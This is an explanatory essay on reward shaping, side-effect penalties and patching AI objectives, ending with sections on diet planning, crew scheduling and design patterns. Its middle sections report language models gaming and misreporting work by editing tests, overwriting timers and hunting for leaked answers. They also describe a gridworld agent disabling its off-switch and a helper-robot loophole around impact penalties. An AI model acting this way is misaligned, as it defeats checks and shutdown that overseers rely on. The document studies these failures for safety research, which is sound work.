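In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

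Suppose the cyclist earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal. On one lap of a circle, its distance from the goal might go from 100 metres to 80 and back to 100. It earns 20 points on the way in and loses nothing on the way out. After five laps it has earned 100 points, as much as it would get for riding to the goal, and it can keep going. Deducting a point for each metre it moves away makes every lap worth zero.

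Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function that gives each state $s$ a number, called its potential. For the cyclist, it could be minus the distance to the goal. When the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds the reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which future rewards lose value with each step of delay. Adding $F$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is that the terms cancel when they are added up over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

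$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the system arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right approaches zero over time, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the system started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. If the task can end, the potential should be zero at every ending, because otherwise the added reward might lead the system to choose one ending over another.

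Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards.

The theorem covers rewards that guide a system towards an objective that is already right. Such rewards never change which policy is best, so they can't correct a wrong objective. The student's turn penalty had to change which route was best, and it did so because two routes with the same start and end can have different numbers of turns. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any patch intended to change the optimum.

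### Relative reachability

The student could name the fault he wanted to remove, but the designer of a household robot can't list everything it might break. Some researchers have therefore tried to replace the many separate penalties with a single penalty on side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task doesn't require.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the ordinary reward. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state. The weight should be high enough to make a robot walk round a vase, which takes a few extra seconds, but low enough to let it break eggs when somebody has asked for an omelette.

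One simple measure of distance is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make that impossible, so both get the same maximum penalty. In a test of this measure, a simulated agent in a gridworld (a small world of squares) had to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shorter route left the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it where the agent could still move it. The agent could not restore the exact starting position in either case, so the penalties were equal and it took the shorter route.

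Relative reachability counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it is already there. If $s_t$ is the current state, $s_t'$ the baseline and $|S|$ the number of possible states, the distance is

$$d(s_t; s_t') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s_t';s) - R(s_t;s),\; 0\big)$$

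Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. With this penalty, the agent took the longer route.

The measure rises with the damage, but each further breakage adds less, which may not be what people want. Suppose a room contains vases that are each whole or broken, every combination counts as one state, and all that matters is whether a state can be reached. Breaking the first vase puts half of the states out of reach, and breaking the second removes half of the rest. The penalty is 0.5 after one vase and 0.97 after five, so the sixth adds less than 0.02. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, possibly with weights learned from human feedback.

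The choice of baseline caused further failures. Krakovna and colleagues first used the world's starting state as the baseline. In their sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Once the person eats the dish, the starting state can't be reached again, so the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. They call this interference.

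The fix was to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to stop them. But in the next test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell off the end. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

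A second repair, the stepwise baseline, compares each action only with doing nothing for that one step. The agent then incurs a penalty once for saving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. On its own, this baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the baseline already includes the breakage by then. The penalty therefore has to compare how the world would develop after the action with how it would develop after doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case.

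With that addition, relative reachability passed the sushi, vase and box tests. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each test and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. This weakens the results, because a designer who had such a measure would have little need for a general penalty. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that doing nothing isn't always a safe comparison. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash, so the penalty would ignore coffee spilled in the car.

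### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline as part of a related penalty. Breaking a factory's equipment interferes with nearly every purpose the factory could serve, including the one its owners intend. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different objectives will therefore probably still be able to pursue the right one after somebody corrects it.

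They give the agent extra objectives $R_1, \dots, R_N$ beside its main one, $R$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how much of objective $R_i$ the agent could still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

This method is called attainable utility preservation. The extra objectives can even be random. In a test where a crate could get stuck in a corner, five random objectives were enough to stop the agent from pushing it there.

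Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method in five gridworlds. All the versions below except the agent with no penalty could plan ahead with a perfect model of the world:

| Version | Crate in a corner | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
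| Baseline is the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Baseline is never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Only losses of ability count | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the off-switch test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled a switch within two steps. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Penalising gains as well as losses fixed this. The original form of relative reachability also failed this test and the vase test, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their baseline and with gains included. The advantage therefore seems to come from these two choices rather than from the random objectives.

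When the weight $\lambda$ was too low, the side effects returned, and when it was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced all the extra objectives to zero and made the fraction in the formula equal to 1. The agent's reward for finishing was therefore $1 - \lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The first errors would then be failures to act, which cause less harm than broken equipment.

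### Loopholes through helpers

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a way around these penalties that Stuart Armstrong found. In his gridworld, the agent's goal is for a robot, either itself or another, to press a blue button. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's own ability to reach a red button. The agent can build a second robot from nearby parts.

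With the stepwise baseline, an agent incurs no penalty when it does nothing, because its action and the baseline are the same. It can therefore build a helper and then stand still while the helper acts without restriction. Only building the helper could trigger the penalty, and the agent avoids this by programming the helper to do nothing for its first two turns, so that the agent's route to the red button stays clear and the same length.

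Measuring the penalty against a world in which the agent never acted restricts the helper more, but not completely. The agent can't go near the red button without a penalty, because that would make the button easier for it to reach. The helper can go right past the button, as long as it doesn't press it and the agent can't order it to. Armstrong argues that, in general, the agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own options, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. It might not need a helper to do this. If it made itself unable to turn, it could walk past the red button without penalty, since it could no longer reach it.

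Under that baseline, a penalty on losses of ability still worked in his examples when the agent could build helpers. But helpers undermine the penalty on gains, which kept agents from disabling their off-switches.

One proposed fix is to penalise gains in the agent's ability to achieve its main objective instead of the extra objectives. A helper that makes the blue button easier to reach would then raise the penalty. But ordinary progress towards the button also raises that ability slightly, so somebody still has to decide how much of a gain to allow.

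### Side-effect research in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has extended the idea from gridworlds to language-model agents, which can send emails, edit files and run programs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation so that the penalty weight rises after each observed failure and falls when no failure is observed, which keeps the long-run failure rate near a chosen target. This removes the need to guess the weight, provided that somebody can detect the failures.

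Much of the other work measures side effects without proposing a general penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something it had no authority to do, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The figure was still 12.8 per cent among runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only whether the task was completed would miss most of these errors. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls such cases "harmful success" and looks for them in coding agents, which may finish a job but also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls. It warns that users may not notice the harm because the task succeeded.

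These benchmarks don't use a general formula for side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, each task has its own test of which actions the user had authorised. Such tests are more precise than counting reachable states, but somebody has to write one for every task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ambiguous requests led to violations most often, in 38.8 per cent of runs, compared with an average of 8.4 per cent for the other kinds of task. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. It experiments instead with training agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request left this unclear.

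## Patching the rewards and instructions of trained AI systems

A linear program is solved from scratch each time, so a cap on bran takes full effect on the next run. Trained AI systems respond to patches less directly. During training, developers use an objective to score a system's behaviour, and the scores gradually change how it behaves. The scoring stops when training ends, but the system keeps the behaviour it learned and applies it in situations the objective never covered. Developers who dislike the result can change how they score its behaviour and train it again, or add instructions without retraining it.

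### How a test score becomes a habit

Developers train coding models largely by reinforcement learning on real software projects. As *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes, they start from a project with a reported fault that has since been repaired, and restore the code to its state before the repair. They give the model the fault report and reward it if its changes pass tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can do this for a very large number of tasks.

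The tests are a proxy for a correct repair. A model can pass them without repairing the code by editing the tests, by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs, or by making the program exit early with a success signal. If the developers copied the project carelessly, its version history may still contain the original repair, and the model can look it up.

Some simple arithmetic shows how training could turn a rare trick into the usual approach. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a hard kind of task 98 per cent of the time and passes one time in ten. In the other 2 per cent of cases it uses a trick that always passes. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each approach by its pass rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. The odds in favour of the trick grow tenfold each round:

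$$\frac{2}{98} \to \frac{20}{98} \to \frac{200}{98} \to \frac{2000}{98}$$

The trick's share therefore rises over three rounds from 2 per cent to 17, 67 and then 95 per cent. On an easy task, where honest attempts pass 95 per cent of the time, it rises only to 2.3 per cent. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever behaviour came before the reward.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such training affects behaviour elsewhere. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers test whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers. In another, a model has a list of tasks, one of which is to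 summarise an article whose file is empty. A program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so the model can pass by making up a summary.

They compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because developers had trained these models on a lot of coding and maths problems. Some of the increase may also come from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

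### How often models cheat on tests

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes overwrote the timer that measured its program's speed, or copied an answer that the grading program had already worked out. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, which asks for a faster version of a training script, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR suggests that the rates differ partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, and perhaps because those tasks were harder.

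METR was testing a finished model, so the scores on these tasks did not change o3. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned during training, when scores did change it.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the benchmark, so a low rate on one set of tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the highest rate for any model was 13.9 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated. In *SpecBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 cheated 84 per cent of the time on a set of tasks that require writing fast low-level programs.

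Comparisons between successive models on the same benchmark are more informative. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. They counted an attempt as confirmed cheating only if they had evidence of a specific trick, of the model's knowingly choosing it, and of a connection to the grade. Their figures show the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing attempt cheated:

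| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Cheating rose steeply and then fell steeply at both companies. Fable 5 cheated on 67 per cent of the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed, so the fall isn't just an effect of comparing different tasks. Fable 5 also passed 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 didn't, and it cheated on 12 of them, as we would expect if the newer model had stopped cheating on tasks it couldn't solve honestly.

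These figures are good evidence against the idea that more capable models must cheat more, but they don't show what caused the improvement. Luo and colleagues did not ensure that the models had equal access to version histories or the internet, and they treat the comparison as purely descriptive.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard setup, and METR (2026) got three very different estimates for it:

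| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate is extremely uncertain. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

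### Telling a model not to cheat

An instruction is the cheapest patch. METR added four different ones to the script-speeding task, ran o3 20 times with each, and checked whether its first response contained a plan to cheat:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
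| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the script will help Alzheimer's research | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, the differences between these rows mean little. A result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 58 and 92 per cent, so there is no good reason to think asking for intended methods made the behaviour more common. But none of the instructions came close to stopping it.

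A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, repeated the experiment and found cheating in 10 runs out of 10. Clearer rules didn't help. A warning that any attempt at cheating would result in disqualification reduced cheating to 3 runs out of 10, though the participant considered this fix brittle and couldn't explain why it worked.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids judging what counts as cheating by using coding tests that can't be passed honestly. The researchers changed the tests for ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. They told the models to follow the description when the two conflicted, so any model that passed the tests had cheated.

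On short, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions, but only 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Strict instructions helped much less on larger tasks from real software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent.

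Giving the models a way to stop worked better for some of them. If a linear program has contradictory constraints, the solver reports that there is no solution, but a coding agent may keep trying until it finds something that passes. Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging it for a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but Opus 4.1's changed much less.

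Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar difference between developers. Allowing models to give up or skip an impossible task greatly reduced exploitation by OpenAI's and xAI's models, while other models' rates stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers also tried forbidding the exact exploit in each setting. This reduced exploitation almost to zero in a sales setting, where a model short of its quota can record an invalid sale, but helped much less in the two settings with faulty coding tests.

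The experimenters knew which exploit to forbid because they had designed the settings. They point out that people using a model for real work wouldn't know all the exploits, so instructions would probably help them less. An instruction against one exploit may not cover the next, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky described with penalties.

None of these experiments changed the model. The instructions suppressed the habit to varying degrees while they were in force, but didn't remove it.

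### Closing the routes to a false pass

Developers can also change the tests or limit what a model can access. In ImpossibleBench, making the test files read-only stopped models from editing them. This worked especially well on Opus 4.1, because it cheated mostly by editing tests. But models could still write code that recognised the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 already used a wider range of methods. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks.

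Read-only access blocks one method, while hiding the tests removes information that every method needs. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction in three case studies of benchmark repair. They found that blocking a recorded exploit was not enough, because the protected information could still be available by another route. They therefore tested each repair with fresh attempts as well as a replay of the old exploit. Patching ended once the repairs covered the information itself rather than one way of getting it. With the final patches in place, none of the new attempts reached the protected information, and every pass appeared legitimate.

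Some developers look for exploits before a model finds them in training. Luo and colleagues describe a system in which one AI agent tries to cheat, a second repairs the test and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. On a benchmark called KernelBench, the system reduced the success rate of attacks from 62 per cent to zero. The Chinese company Xiaomi similarly uses an agent to search its training tasks for leaked answers. Using agents makes patching exploits one by one much faster, but a more capable model may still find exploits that the agents missed.

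Gui's experiment shows what may remain after such repairs. He gave coding models from six developers 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux operating system. He removed all later changes from the version histories and blocked internet access, so there was no existing answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one in at least some of its runs. They searched the version history, then its underlying storage, and in some cases the rest of the disk. More of them did so on the harder tasks, which fits the arithmetic about rare tricks.

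Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but he compared finished models and didn't vary their training. His definition of cheating is also broad enough to include listing the software libraries installed on the machine. A programmer might do that for ordinary reasons, so his results probably include some innocent behaviour.

If he is broadly right, fixing a test after training keeps the score reliable but does not change the model's habits. To prevent those habits from forming, developers need to fix the test before using it as a source of reward.

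### Changing what the training teaches

Developers could instead detect cheating during training and penalise it. METR warned in 2025, and again in 2026, that this may teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so a fall in observed cheating doesn't by itself prove that the model has stopped. METR suggests using each detected case to fix the scoring program rather than to penalise the model.

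Another method, called inoculation prompting, leaves the score as it is. Developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. One such instruction, printed in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), includes the request "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and an explanation that this will help the developers understand their training tasks better. A model that then cheats is following instructions, so developers hope that training will strengthen cheating on request without making it a general habit.

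*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried this with two small models. Both cheated in nearly every training task while the instruction was present and hardly ever once it was removed. Anthropic has used the method on a much larger scale. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning in 2025, and Anthropic later used it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The method may matter for more than test scores, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list the MacDiarmid study among several in which rewarding certain hacks made other behaviour worse.

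An inoculated model still cheats when certain words appear. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes the protection against reward hacking as only partial, and cites evidence that sentences resembling the training instruction can trigger bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog adds that developers may find it hard to choose a good instruction in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that another way of changing the training context, training on synthetic documents, did not protect models against the misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

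The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need to go beyond "ad-hoc behavioral patches". Its alternatives include more detailed rewards, limits on how far training can change a model, and evaluators that developers update as the model improves. Updating the evaluator resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep revising a proxy, and both depend on developers noticing what the current evaluator or proxy misses.

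### Automated repairs of ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report much more encouraging results. They used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including reward hacking, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small open model for about half an hour. It then saw the results on three to five benchmarks and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

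The way they scored the methods matters, because the agents were optimisers too. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 60 to 80 per cent has closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. A method that closes 60, 60 and 1 per cent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of only 15 per cent, so an agent gained little by improving results on two benchmarks at the expense of the third. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or instruction following.

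For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and in simulated conversations the new models did better than the originals on nearly every failure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This suggests that optimising for several different measures of the same fault can improve a model more broadly than optimising for one.

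The study also included a test on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

These methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, all of which they excluded from the results. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, a deliberate use of the optimiser's curse.

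The main test of reward hacking used a model with about two billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made exploitation more common in Nishimura-Gasparian's experiments. They also studied only failures that already have benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. This objection applies mainly to failures that researchers haven't yet learned to measure.

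### Whether the written objective is still the main difficulty

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, revisits older warnings that nobody could write down human values well enough for a machine to use. Barnett argues that language models have largely overcome this difficulty. If someone describes a plan to GPT-4 and asks whether it is acceptable, its answer will usually be close to a sensible person's and will take account of things the questioner never mentioned. Developers could use such judgements instead of a long list of constraints.

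Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI system to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it act accordingly. Barnett had argued that the older warnings exaggerated how hard it is to obtain a usable statement of human values. He had not claimed that understanding would guarantee good behaviour.

METR's results support both sides of this exchange. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan was in line with the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times, so on that task it could recognise a violation that it had planned. On some other tasks, however, it consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

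Language models' judgements also become less reliable as the work gets more complicated. When Zhong and colleagues asked models to detect cheating, the models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger ones. Barnett's argument is convincing for plans that are easy to describe and assess. But if developers use a model's judgement as an objective, training will favour whatever the model overrates, and it may overrate more when the work is long and technical.

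In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, criticises systems that search for whatever plan an evaluator will rate most highly. Such a system benefits from any plan that fools the evaluator, so the evaluator has to be right about every plan the system might find. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The child who cares about being rated as hard-working may do better by deceiving her, while the child who cares about the work itself has no reason to look for mistakes in her judgement. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner adds that reward changes a system during training, but the trained system need not have reward as its goal.

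One difficulty with this argument is that a system that cares about the work must still compare plans, and a powerful search could exploit errors in the system's comparisons. Turner answers that such a system has no wish to fool itself and may avoid searches that would do so. Another difficulty is that developers don't choose between the two children directly. They reward what they can measure, which may produce the child who cares about the rating.

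The evidence from inoculation prompting supports Turner's view. Two models can cheat equally and earn the same score in training, yet may behave differently afterwards because one had permission to cheat. The title of a 2025 paper by Azarbal and colleagues, including Turner, states that a related technique reduces such behaviour "without modifying the specification". What a model learns evidently depends on more than the written objective.

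But reinforcement learning made models more likely to pursue a score in most of Nishimura-Gasparian's settings, although in two of them the model is simply told which answer or action will earn the most. Developers who accept Turner's argument therefore still have to decide what to reward. If their tests accept false repairs, they may train a model to care about passing tests.

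## Specifying the parts a solution may be built from

Caps, penalties and instructions not to cheat are all meant to exclude bad candidates from a wide range. A designer can instead give the optimiser a set of parts that people already accept and rules for joining them. The optimiser then searches only the combinations that the rules allow.

Someone who plans a week's dinners from a cookbook doesn't need a rule against two pounds of bran, because no recipe calls for that much. A planner who starts from raw foods, as Dantzig did, has to add a rule for bran, then one for molasses, then one for each other food that turns up in excessive amounts.

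The designer still needs an objective, because some acceptable combinations are better than others. But the objective no longer has to cover anything the parts already guarantee. If every dish is edible, the score can measure only price or calories.

The rules for combining parts matter as much as the parts. A program that could choose any number of servings might prescribe twelve bowls of the cheapest soup, which is a corner solution made of recipes instead of foods. A rule that each dinner has one soup, one main course and one dessert prevents this.

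### Two descriptions of the same choices

Any set of solutions that can be specified with building blocks can also be specified with constraints. Suppose a cook may use up to 100 g of oats and up to 200 g of milk. On a graph, the permitted mixtures form a rectangle whose corners are nothing, 100 g of oats alone, 200 g of milk alone, and both together. The permitted mixtures are exactly the weighted averages of these four. For example, 50 g of oats with 100 g of milk is halfway between "both" and "nothing". The two limits and the four corners therefore describe the same set of mixtures.

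In 1960 Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method for solving large linear programs that relies on this fact. If linear constraints enclose a bounded region with corners $v_1, \dots, v_K$, then

$$\{x : Ax \le b\} = \Big\{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k v_k \;:\; \lambda_k \ge 0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k = 1\Big\}$$

The left side lists the constraints on $x$. The right side lists ready-made solutions $v_k$, and the optimiser chooses a weight $\lambda_k$ for each one. Both sides describe the same set of points, so the best answer is the same.

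The list of constraints for a region can be far shorter or far longer than the list of its corners. If each of Stigler's 77 foods has its own upper limit, there are 154 constraints, including the 77 that keep amounts from being negative, but about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ corners. Suppose instead that a man will accept changes to his usual amounts of 20 foods that total at most 100 g, counting both increases and decreases. The region has only 40 corners, each of which adds or removes 100 g of one food, but describing it takes more than a million linear constraints on the 20 amounts. A modeller can shorten that list by introducing extra variables.

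Solvers that use the Dantzig–Wolfe method rarely list all the corners. They start with a few and search for others that would improve the answer. That search uses the written constraints, so the corners it finds can't reflect a rule that nobody wrote down.

Parts that come from practice are different. Suppose the cook's book contains only porridge, made from 100 g of oats and 200 g of milk, and a plain glass of milk of the same size. The averages of these two and "nothing" form a triangle instead of a rectangle, because the corner with 100 g of dry oats is missing. Every mixture in the triangle satisfies an extra constraint:

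$$\text{milk} \ge 2 \times \text{oats}$$

Anyone could have added this line to the original problem, but only after realising it was needed. The author of the recipe never had to write it, because she had cooked porridge and knew how much milk it took. A cookbook contains thousands of such relationships between ingredients, most of which nobody has ever listed.

The advantage of building blocks depends on how many rules the designer has left out. If she knows every rule, she can use whichever description is easier to solve.

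### Menus and flight crews

In the 1960s Joseph Balintfy, then at Tulane University, developed computer programs that planned hospital menus by choosing among recipes instead of raw foods. If one serving of recipe $r$ contains $a_{jr}$ grams of food $j$, and the menu has $y_r$ servings of it, the total amount of food $j$ is

$$x_j = \sum_r a_{jr}\, y_r$$

The program chooses the $y_r$, so it can no longer change one food by itself. Suppose the only recipe with bran is a muffin that contains 30 g, and the menu allows one muffin at each of three meals. The menu then provides at most 90 g of bran a day without a separate limit on bran, while Dantzig's two pounds would take about 30 muffins.

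Menu planners still need minimums for nutrients and limits on how often a dish is repeated, but a poor objective can do much less harm when the parts are recipes. If a program maximised Dantzig's dry weight over a set of ordinary menus, it would choose the driest one, which patients might complain about but could still eat.

Airlines also plan with ready-made parts. A crew pairing is a sequence of flights that starts and ends at the crew's home base, often with nights away in between. The airline first generates pairings that comply with the limits on working hours and rest. An optimiser then chooses the cheapest set that covers every flight exactly once:

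$$\text{minimise } \sum_p c_p\, y_p \quad \text{subject to } \sum_{p \,\ni f} y_p = 1 \text{ for every flight } f, \quad y_p \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $y_p$ is 1 if the airline uses pairing $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_p$ is the pairing's cost, including hotels and any guaranteed pay. A rule such as "at least ten hours' rest after a long day" is easy to check on a complete pairing but awkward to state as a limit on individual flights. A large airline can have many millions of legal pairings, so its software usually generates the useful ones during the search, as in the Dantzig–Wolfe method.

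The rules on hours and rest are already in regulations and labour agreements, so pairings mainly make the problem easier to solve. They would reflect unwritten knowledge only if the airline took them from past schedules. A sequence that crews had flown for years would probably leave enough time to cross a crowded terminal, even if no rule required it.

### From misfits to patterns

The architect Christopher Alexander first advised designers to eliminate faults, and later gave them parts to build with. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), he argued that people find it hard to say what makes a design good but easily notice where it fails, such as a kettle whose handle is too hot to hold. He called these failures misfits, and thought a designer should list the possible ones and look for a form that has none, though in principle the list never ends. For a village in India, Alexander listed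 141 requirements and grouped those that affected each other, so that a designer could deal with one group at a time.

*A Pattern Language* (1977), which he wrote with Sara Ishikawa, Murray Silverstein and others, instead offers 253 patterns. Each pattern describes a recurring problem and the core of a solution. It also names the larger patterns it belongs to and the smaller ones that complete it. One pattern recommends making balconies at least six feet deep, because people hardly ever use shallower ones. An architect who follows it avoids several misfits at once, such as having no room for a table, without having to list them.

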